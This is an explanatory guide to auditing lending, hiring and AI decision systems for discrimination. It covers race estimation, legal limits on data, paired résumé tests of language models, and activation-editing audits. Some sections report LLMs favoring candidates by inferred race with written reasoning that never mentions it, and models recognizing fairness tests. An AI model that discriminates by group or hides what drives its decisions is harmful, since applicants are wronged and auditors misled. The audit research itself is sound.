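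Design documents can show what the model itself can't, such as what the developers trained it to predict. A model trained to predict past approvals will tend to copy the loan officers' prejudices, as the British medical school's program copied those of its admissions staff, while a model trained to predict defaults may not. Design documents may also contain evidence of the intent that *Feeney* requires.

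### Which records to request

The records should let the auditor reconstruct each past decision. They need to include refusals and withdrawn applications, because a file of loans approved under Rule 2 would contain nobody from district N. They should show the inputs the lender had on the day it decided, since credit files change. The auditor also needs records of any later defaults and of every case where staff overrode the rule.

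Each record should include the rule version and cutoff that applied. If the lender moved from Rule 1 to Rule 2 halfway through the year and the file doesn't include the change, the auditor will measure a gap of about 60 points, which neither rule produces.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but leaves open some choices about data and scope. Cen and Alur note that auditors must generally use records from the tool's actual use, but that an employer may leave out certain periods if it discloses the choice. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

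### What investigators have lacked

Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, studied 15 US enforcement actions to see where investigators had difficulty. They searched two legal databases, which returned 88 results, including duplicates, and then searched more widely for settlements and agency cases. They kept lawsuits, regulators' actions and complaints to regulators, and dropped cases in which the algorithm or the discrimination was incidental.

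Some of the gaps they describe are in method. Investigators had no efficient way to search for an equally accurate rule with a smaller disparity, or to measure the impact of a system as complex as ad delivery. They also struggled to trace bias from one score into another. In a case against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, the plaintiffs objected partly to its use of credit scores to calculate its own score. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its product.

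An agency can compel a company to hand over data, but Chien and colleagues report that companies often provide incomplete or inconsistent material, because they documented their systems poorly or are withholding information. Investigators may have to piece together an old version of a model from fragments of code and logs, and their findings can depend on which years of data survive. People who don't know that an algorithm judged them also have no reason to complain.

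Good records helped in two of the cases. When customers complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator investigated the bank behind it. The bank could identify the factors behind each disputed decision, and the regulator ran a regression on its lending and found no unlawful discrimination. In a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union, mortgage applicants cited research based on public data about mortgage applications, which the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report.

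Chien and colleagues looked for the most important themes and did not count how many of the 15 investigations lacked each kind of information. They also worked from public documents, and many of the cases ended in settlements or were still pending, so they could not determine how often missing data changed a result.

In 2007, the insurer Allstate settled a lawsuit over allegedly discriminatory premiums, but it had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could use its files to notify the people the settlement covered. An auditor without group labels can still run attribute-change and paired tests, because the auditor chooses the attribute in those tests. But to compare how real people were treated, the auditor has to find out or estimate which group each person belongs to.

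### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on the race of people with a given surname with figures on where members of each racial group live. The probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

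Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in that area. Dividing by the sum over every group r′ makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Her census tract, a neighborhood of a few thousand people, holds 0.03% of all Black residents and 0.005% of all White residents.

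1. For Black, multiply the surname share by the tract share: 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012.
2. For White, do the same: 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003.
3. Divide the figure for Black by the total: 0.00012 / 0.00015 = 80%.

Her surname alone makes it more likely that she is White. But a Black person is six times as likely as a White person to live in her tract, and this outweighs the surname.

The calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) call this assumption implausible in many settings, for instance because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. An extended version of BISG adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

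If an applicant has an estimated 0.8 probability of being Black and 0.2 of being White, an auditor can label her Black, which will be wrong for one in five people like her, or count her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. Some auditors assign a label only above a chosen probability, but Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the measured disparity can depend heavily on that threshold. These estimates only label the audit data. A separate proxy test is needed to determine whether the lender's own rule uses surname or address to stand in for race.

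Federal agencies relied on estimated race in 2013, when they ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing. Republican staff on a House committee later called the approach "junk science". Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements nevertheless relies on a privacy-enhanced version of BISG, a method that estimates race from surname and location.

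### How wrong labels shrink a real gap

Suppose a rule approves 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 2. The groups are equally large, and 20% of the labels in each are wrong at random. The people labeled as group 1 are 80% group 1 and 20% group 2, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% = 78%. The approval rate for people labeled as group 2 is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%. The auditor measures a gap of 6 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

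If two groups are the same size and a fraction e of the labels in each is wrong, the measured gap between them is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. With an error rate of 20%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 10. The auditor could divide 6 by 0.6 to recover the true gap, but only if they know the error rate and the errors are random.

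The measured gap shrinks more when one group is small. If group 2 makes up only 100 of 1,000 applicants and 20% of labels are again wrong, the auditor labels 260 people as group 2, of whom 180 belong to group 1. A true 10-point gap then appears as 2.8 points. If the auditor reports only that 80% of the labels are correct, readers cannot tell that the gap has shrunk this much.

### How wrong labels create a false gap

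Errors in labels that depend on an address are seldom random. BISG tends to mislabel people who live mostly among members of another group, and those people may also differ in income from the rest of their own group.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, half with higher incomes and half with lower. A lender approves 90% of those with higher incomes and 50% of those with lower incomes, whatever their group, so both groups have a 70% approval rate. But 20 of the higher-income members of group 2 live in areas where most people belong to group 1, so the auditor's method labels them as group 1. It also labels 20 lower-income members of group 1 as group 2, because they live in areas where most people belong to group 2.

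The people labeled as group 1 now include 70 with higher incomes and 30 with lower incomes, and their approval rate is 78%. Those labeled as group 2 include 30 with higher incomes and 70 with lower incomes, and their approval rate is 62%. The auditor reports a 16-point gap, although the two groups' true approval rates are equal. The error rate is 20% in each group, the same as in the example where errors shrank the gap.

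Xin and colleagues looked for both effects in North Carolina, where voter records contain names, addresses and self-reported race. They took published car insurance prices for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They assigned each of about 1.85 million voters the average price for their ZIP code, sex and age group. They then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and ZIP code, and assigned the most probable group.

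About 74% of the voters the method labeled Black had reported being Black, and nearly 22% had reported being White. The method also labeled 32% of Black voters as White.

To isolate the shrinkage, the researchers replaced each voter's price with the average price among voters of the same self-reported race, then compared those averages across estimated race labels. They also compared actual prices across the estimated labels, as an auditor without self-reported race data would have to.

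| Extra monthly price compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Shrinkage from wrong labels only | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mislabeling alone would have shrunk the estimated price gap for Black voters by about a third, but the auditor would have overstated the gap by 29% because address affects both the price and the estimated race. A White voter in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be labeled Black, and prices there also tend to be higher. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the two kinds of error nearly offset each other or left the estimated gap too small.

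After controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). In a separate analysis of 100 ZIP codes, labeling errors increased the further a ZIP code's racial mix was from the state's average. The errors that this pattern did not explain were still related to prices.

The design makes these errors easy to find because the prices vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. A lender's decisions also depend on individual credit histories, so the distortion in a lending audit could be smaller. An auditor can check by collecting self-reported race from a sample of applicants and testing whether the labeling errors are related to the decisions.

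Statisticians have also proposed corrections. Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the data. BIRDiE gives a single corrected estimate, but it assumes that surname is unrelated to the decision among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That assumption may be reasonable for a credit score that never uses names, but it would fail for a résumé screener that reacts to names, which is the behavior paired tests are designed to detect.

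### Laws that limit the collection of labels

Asking people directly would avoid most of these errors, but the law often restricts it. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race or ethnicity, with an exception for lenders that test their own compliance. For mortgages, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect this information. A bank may therefore have self-reported race for its home loans but need estimates for its car loans.

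Regulators also disagree about whether audits may use estimates of race or sex. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an auditor of a hiring tool may not use imputed or inferred race or sex, so the comparison excludes applicants who did not report theirs. New York State's guidance for insurers and Colorado's draft testing rules contemplate inferring race when an insurer has not recorded it.

US employers have had a reason to keep group labels since 1966, when the EEOC began collecting annual workforce reports. Private employers with 100 or more employees now report how many people work in each job category by race and sex. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end these reports, similar ones from unions, governments, schools and colleges, and the related record-keeping rules. It took comments until August 24.

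The commission argues that the reports may push employers to balance their workforces by race, that the categories are arbitrary, and that collecting the data without an allegation of discrimination may be unconstitutional. It would still request group data when investigating a particular charge. But a charge depends on someone suspecting discrimination, and a person rejected by software may have little reason to suspect it. The reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so the change would harm audits of promotion and pay more than audits of hiring.

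In the EU the obstacle is data protection law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of several kinds of sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex is not on the list, so European auditors can usually obtain sex labels more easily than ethnic ones. Estimating ethnicity from surnames probably does not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, such as a spouse's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation.

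The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for systems the act classifies as high-risk, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

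The company may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. The text of the article, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, sets further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The company pseudonymizes and secures the data and limits their re-use.
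- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
- The company records why it needed the data.

The wider exception permits bias testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Providers can use the exception before then to prepare.

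Some audits fall outside Article 4a. The act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a scoring formula written by hand may not qualify. A claimant's expert or an independent researcher is neither a provider nor a user of the system and would need another exception, such as the GDPR's exceptions for legal claims and research. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026 (Rudl, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), but the changes are not yet law.

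The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. To be cautious, the auditor can write the test and have the company run it on its own computers, returning only totals for each group. The auditor then has to trust that the company ran the test on the right records. The company should keep those totals, since it may have deleted the individual labels by the time anyone disputes the result.

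## Change the attribute and see whether the decision changes

To test whether a rule uses a protected attribute, an auditor can change the attribute and run the rule again. This requires query access but no group labels. If the rule receives the attribute as a separate field, the test is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute. A rule that reads résumés may have no such field. The auditor then has to signal race or sex another way, usually with a name, and consider what else the name might signal.

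### The attribute-change test

1. Take a set of past applications and check that the rule still returns the decisions on file.
2. In each application, change the recorded attribute and any field that merely repeats it, such as "Mr." or "Ms." Leave every other input alone.
3. Run the rule again and record the new decision, along with the new score if the rule produces one.
4. Count the decisions that changed, separately for each direction.

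The fictitious lender's Rule 1 predicts risk from group and district, and the lender declines anyone above 10.5%. The test gives these results:

| | Applicants | Risk as recorded | Risk with group changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, outside N | 800 | 4% | 10% | Approved both times |
| Group 1, in N | 200 | 6% | 12% | Approved, then declined |
| Group 2, outside N | 300 | 10% | 4% | Approved both times |
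| Group 2, in N | 700 | 12% | 6% | Declined, then approved |

The predicted risk changes for all 2,000 applicants, and the decision changes for 900 of them. The 700 people in the last row are the ones with a grievance, because group is a but-for cause of their refusal.

If the rule is fixed and the result repeats, a single changed decision proves direct reliance without a significance test. The choice of cases still matters, because no decision changes outside district N, and an audit that tested only cases from elsewhere would miss the reliance. Estimating how often the reliance affects people also requires a representative sample.

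Rules 2 and 3 have no group field, so there is nothing to change and the count is zero for both. Any rule that never receives the attribute passes this way, so a lender could pass by deleting the attribute's column. For such a rule, "not applicable" is a more accurate entry in the audit report than "passed".

### How much an input contributes

The number of changed decisions does not tell an auditor how much of the gap between groups comes from the attribute. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), propose a measure that does. The auditor picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the approval rate for women or the gap between two groups. The influence of input i on Q is

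ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here X stands for the real applicants, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same applicants after the auditor replaces input i with a value drawn at random from the whole population. The random draw removes any correlation between that input and the others.

In one example, a moving company's hiring software receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The software approves 20% of women. Replacing each woman's gender with a random value changes nothing, but randomizing her lifting score raises women's hiring by 20%. The software is therefore using lifting ability rather than gender, and the company may be able to justify that.

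Under the lender's Rule 1, the gap in approval rates is 70 percentage points. Suppose an auditor gives every applicant a random group label, half of them group 1 and half group 2, and leaves the districts as they are. The approval rate becomes 90% for people who really belong to group 1 and 65% for those who really belong to group 2. The gap falls to 25 points, so the influence of group on the gap is 45 points. If the auditor instead assigns districts at random and keeps the true groups, the gap falls to 45 points, so the influence of district is 25 points.

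Under Rule 2, group has no influence and district accounts for the whole 50-point gap. The result is the same for Rule 3 with the cutoff lowered to 8%. Yet only Rule 2 gives district extra weight because of who lives there. Input influence identifies the input that produces a gap, but an auditor can't use it to find out why the rule gives that input its weight.

Changing one input at a time can also miss reliance. Datta and colleagues describe a rule that approves only people who are both old and well paid. A young person on a low income would still be refused if only one of those facts changed. In a model they trained to predict income, no single input could change the result for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined. They therefore also measure the influence of sets of inputs. To measure what each input contributes, they average what it adds across all the orders in which the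 inputs could be changed, which is called the Shapley value. An auditor who suspects that a file indicates sex in several places should change all of them together.

### Applicants who could not exist

Random replacement can create people who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats a warning about shuffled data sets that contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Changing "male" to "female" on a file that mentions treatment for prostate cancer has the same effect. The model's training data contained no such case, so its output may mean very little.

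The problem is worst for flexible models with correlated inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows this in a simulation with ten inputs, two of them correlated. The simulation's formula sets the true importance of each input, so errors in the estimates are visible. The standard importance measures can become more misleading as the correlation gets stronger.

*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) explains why accurate models can behave oddly on such cases. Suppose that nearly all young applicants have low incomes and nearly all older ones have high incomes. A model that uses only income, one that uses only age and one that uses both will make almost the same predictions about real applicants. Training rewards accuracy on real applicants, so it does not favor any of the three, even though only the one that uses only income would be safe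 from a claim of age discrimination.

It is better to drop only the impossible cases, keep the rare ones, and report how many decisions changed among each kind. Dropping every unusual case would remove the cases that distinguish the three models. A young applicant with a high income is rare but real, and she is the person the second model would harm. In the lender's data, all four combinations of group and district contain real applicants, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

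Sen and colleagues also suggest that developers repair a model by picking an input whose influence looks suspicious, obtaining correct answers for cases that vary only that input, and retraining the model with those cases included. In their experiments, this brought the input's influence closer to its intended level without reducing accuracy on ordinary cases.

### Paired tests with people and résumés

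When a decision-maker has no attribute field to edit, researchers send matched applicants instead. The housing audits of the 1970s used pairs of real people, who could differ in ways nobody had noticed. Written applications are easier to match. In the best-known experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) reports that résumés with names like Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal, which means the résumés with Black names received about a third fewer. Vecchione and colleagues write that Black applicants were about 50% less likely to get a callback, which would be a much larger gap.

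*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) reports the largest modern version. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

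Their results for sex show that an average alone can mislead. Men and women received the same number of contacts overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women, and the standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points. If an audit of hiring software pools warehouse jobs with nursing jobs, it could likewise miss opposite gaps in the two.

A paired test also covers only the stage at which the researchers stop, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the process. They cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and they found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Applicants shortlisted by a résumé screener that passes a paired test may still face a biased interviewer.

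### McNemar's test and an early language model

Paired tests are easy to run at scale on language models, because the auditor can submit thousands of applications without wasting a recruiter's time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models this way. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same schooling and work history, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Each model evaluated one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone screen.

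Most pairs reveal nothing about the direction of a gap, because both candidates get the same answer. The informative ones are the discordant pairs, in which one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 1,396 of these. The White name got the yes in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates is the difference divided by the number of all pairs:

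(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could be chance. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favor the White name, give or take 19. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs built around the same advertisement are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data.

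An attribute-change test needs no such calculation, but a paired test does, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. One changed decision proves only that the model responded to that name. GPT-3.5-turbo favored the Black name in 443 pairs, so it reacted to names for reasons other than a general preference for White candidates. The evidence about race is the difference between the number of pairs favoring the White name and the number favoring the Black name. A difference of zero does not mean that names had no effect, since the changes in each direction may have canceled out.

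The model's gap was about the same size as that of the large employers, which Kline and colleagues put at 2.1 points in their main estimate. Gao and colleagues write that the model's gap exceeds the human one, but they give the human gap as 1.6 points.

None of the thirteen later models in the same audit, released in 2024 or afterwards, significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3 points, though two of these gaps would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men over women by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

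### An audit that found almost nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a different result with 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they put the same 40 names on each of 12 applications and asked for the answer as a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four candidates. They had planned 36 comparisons between groups. Since one or two of these would look significant by chance, they applied a correction, after which none of the 36 was significant. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, well within the range of chance.

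A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in their triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but measured one of 0.05 as 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. In the hiring rankings, they can rule out a penalty against Black candidates of more than about 0.05 positions. Their lending and triage rankings are less precise, so they could have missed a somewhat larger penalty there.

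The order of the candidates mattered about as much as anything else. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect for any demographic group was 0.049. The difference between those two effects is uncertain, so these results don't show that order mattered more. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports the same pattern in four models and 210 résumés. Names, including Indian surnames associated with caste, made little or no difference, but the order of two résumés changed which one the model chose. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

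The models also recognized the most obvious tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under names of different races, and later asked in an open question what the request had been for. It described a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models ranked all the candidates in these sets equally, but they also tied every set of identical applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding preferences. Ranking identical applications equally is reasonable, so this format can't reveal whether a model has a preference.

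Recognition of the test is a less convincing explanation for results from single applications. Models almost never mentioned a bias test when Vohra and Ravikiran asked the open question about single applications. They gave that answer far more often when the question was multiple-choice, but they also did so for sets of applications with no demographic contrast, so offering "a test of fairness" as an option apparently led models to choose it.

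When they reworded the instructions in one check, Black names appeared to lose about 0.3 rating points, but only because a scheduling error had put those names on weaker applications. The effect vanished when every group had the same applications. Every paired test needs a check that the groups are compared on the same cases, especially if the auditor analyzes only part of the data.

### What could reconcile the results

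The two audits disagree less than they seem to. Qwen3.5-397B, the one model included in both, slightly favored Black names in each. Gao and colleagues found an advantage of 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage of 0.03 standard deviations in the model's ratings, with an interval that just reached zero.

A small preference changes a yes-or-no answer only when the candidate is close to the cutoff, just as group changes the lender's approvals only in district N. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements, so some candidates were bound to be borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 applications in each field, so they may have had very few borderline candidates. They also collected ratings, which can change even when a candidate is far from the cutoff. These favored Black names in hiring and lending, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

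The prompts also differed, since Gao and colleagues named a real company in every request, whereas the instructions in the other audit named none. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such details can matter. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models they tested had almost no gap in interview rates by race or sex. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%.

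When Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from the description of Meta's culture, gaps of similar size remained, which suggests that this language was not their main cause. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) gave six small models explicit labels for candidates' race and sex, and found that wording can also shift scores the other way. Advertisements that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White, and competitive language lowered women's scores. In the test for sex, however, the job titles changed along with the language, so they may explain some of that effect.

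The result of an audit also depends on what the auditor asks the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 the same résumés and asked three questions about them. The models rated women as better qualified and were more likely to hire them, but most of the models recommended paying women less. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) also asked for numbers, such as a starting salary or an offer for a used car, and found that GPT-4 and other models of that period generally disadvantaged names associated with Black people and women. Supplying a relevant figure, such as the candidate's previous salary, removed most of the difference, possibly because models rely on stereotypes when they have little other information.

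The change in direction since 2023 probably has to do with the training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive after it has learned to predict text. Gao and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 29 models and 177 occupations. The models favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones, and the later training had shifted how they internally handled race and sex in one direction and disability in the other. If that is right, an audit limited to race and sex could miss the group that the model treats worst.

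An employer can't use these studies to determine whether its own software relies on race or sex. It has to test the model version, instructions, job advertisements and answer format that it uses, and test again when one of them changes. A model that favors Black or female candidates is no safer legally than one that does the opposite, because Title VII protects applicants of every race and both sexes.

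### Changing the attribute inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can change its representation of race or sex without touching the application. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks edit these activations in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
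2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u that separates the two groups.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real application, move its activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If texts about one group average 4 on this scale and texts about the other average 2, the edit sets every application's value to 3. The same method is used for sex.

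In the four open models tested, the edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. General ability, measured by a standard exam for language models, fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The most useful result for an audit comes from applications that contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to each résumé, from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had derived the direction for race from a separate set of texts. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race and acting on it, rather than responding to the colleges' prestige or location. Comparing outputs alone could not have established this.

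Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the influence of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

An auditor can also strengthen the signal, rather than neutralize it, and see whether the decisions change. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) varies the signal in small steps from one end of the scale to the other, which in effect tests a change of attribute even when the decision rule has no field for it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) adds a demographic signal to a model's activations and counts how many credit decisions change. Auditors can use such a test on a model whose ordinary outputs look fair.

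These methods also have the problem of impossible applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* multiplies its signal by up to 40, which may put the model into a state that no real application would produce. The signal can also capture more than the intended attribute. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* derives its signal for race from sentences in African American and mainstream White English, so it may also capture dialect or informality.

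A model can also represent race without using it, so finding a direction for race doesn't prove that race affects the model's decisions. The auditor still has to show that decisions change when the strength of that signal is varied within the range found in real applications. This work requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model from a vendor usually can't do it.

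### The objection that race cannot change on its own

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, object to the idea behind these tests. They argue that race consists partly of the neighborhoods, schools, names and treatment that go with being Black or White in a particular society, so one cannot switch it while holding everything else about a person fixed. An auditor who holds all of those constant has removed much of what race is, and it is unclear what the remaining difference measures. Deciding which differences count as discrimination then requires social and moral judgment, which an experiment cannot provide.

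The objection is weakest against a rule with an attribute field. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), a paper on a different problem, distinguishes changing a value that a program receives from changing the attribute that the value records. The auditor of Rule 1 changes only the group entry in an applicant's file, so she doesn't need to imagine what a group 2 applicant's life would have been like in group 1. She is testing whether changing that entry changes the decision, and that question makes sense under any account of what race is.

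But the objection shows a limit of that answer. If living in district N is part of what it means to belong to group 2, a rule that penalizes the district may be penalizing the group, and the attribute-change test will never detect it.

Names are more difficult, because a name can suggest social class, age or foreign birth as well as race. Salinas and colleagues therefore say that their test measures the effect of names, not of race, and regard it as evidence of disparate impact, not disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues, by contrast, regard their own experiment as evidence of disparate treatment, since an employer who infers race from a name and acts on it has treated applicants differently because of race.

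Kline and colleagues also have evidence on whether employers were reacting to class. Names within each racial group differ in the typical income and education of the parents who choose them, so if employers were reacting to class, contact rates should differ among the Black names and among the White names. The researchers found no significant differences within either group, for first names or surnames. Small differences between names are hard to detect, so class may still play some part, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

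Other audits could not run the same check as fully. Salinas and colleagues gave every Black name the surname Washington and every White name the surname Becker, so anything else those surnames suggest varies along with race. Kline and colleagues had about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. An auditor of a language model can use that many at almost no cost, and can also include names associated with the same race that suggest different class backgrounds.

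Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, two political scientists whom Salinas and colleagues cite, treat race as a bundle of elements, such as a name, a dialect and a neighborhood, some of which a researcher can vary separately. To test a résumé screener, an auditor could change only the name in the first run, the name and college in the second, and the name, college and clubs in the third. If the auditor reports each result separately, a court or regulator can decide which of those differences the law should count as race.

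## Compare past decisions with regression

An auditor has to work from past decisions when the rule can't be run again or when people made the decisions, since nobody can resubmit an application to last year's loan officers with the applicant's group changed. The usual approach is to fit a regression to the records and check whether group still predicts the decision after controlling for income, credit history and other relevant facts. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, write that researchers have used this strategy in hundreds of studies. The results can be wrong if the regression omits a relevant variable or includes one it shouldn't, and correcting one error can make the other worse.

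### What the group coefficient measures

For a yes-or-no decision, the audit regression is

D = α + γG + βX + e

D is 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it refused. G is 1 for an applicant in group 2 and 0 for one in group 1. X stands for the control variables, the facts the auditor wants to hold equal when comparing applicants, and e is the part of the decision that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient γ estimates the conditional disparity, which is group 2's approval rate minus group 1's among people with the same X. Without controls, γ is the raw gap in approval rates.

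If the gap varies among applicants, γ is a weighted average of the different gaps. Under the fictitious lender's Rule 1, the gap in approvals is zero outside district N and −100 points inside it, and a regression that controls for district gives a γ of −41.6 points. The regression gives more weight to an area if it has more applicants and if they are more evenly divided between the groups. Weighting by the number of group 2 applicants instead would give −70 points. Neither average matches the gap in either area, so the auditor should also report the two gaps separately.

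γ is evidence that a decision-maker relied on group only if the controls include every factor that affects the decision and differs between the groups. No control can be a channel for the discrimination under investigation. The group labels must also be accurate, and the equation must have the right functional form.

Even with complete data, a regression can wrongly suggest that group membership affected decisions if it assumes the wrong shape for the effect of another factor, such as income. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $40,000. Half of group 1 earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000. In group 2, a quarter earn $20,000, half earn $40,000 and a quarter earn $60,000. Two people with the same income always get the same decision. But average income is $40,000 in both groups, and the lender approves 50% of group 1 and 75% of group 2, so a regression that treats the effect of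 income as a straight line shows a 25-point advantage for group 2. Giving each income level its own term removes this false result.

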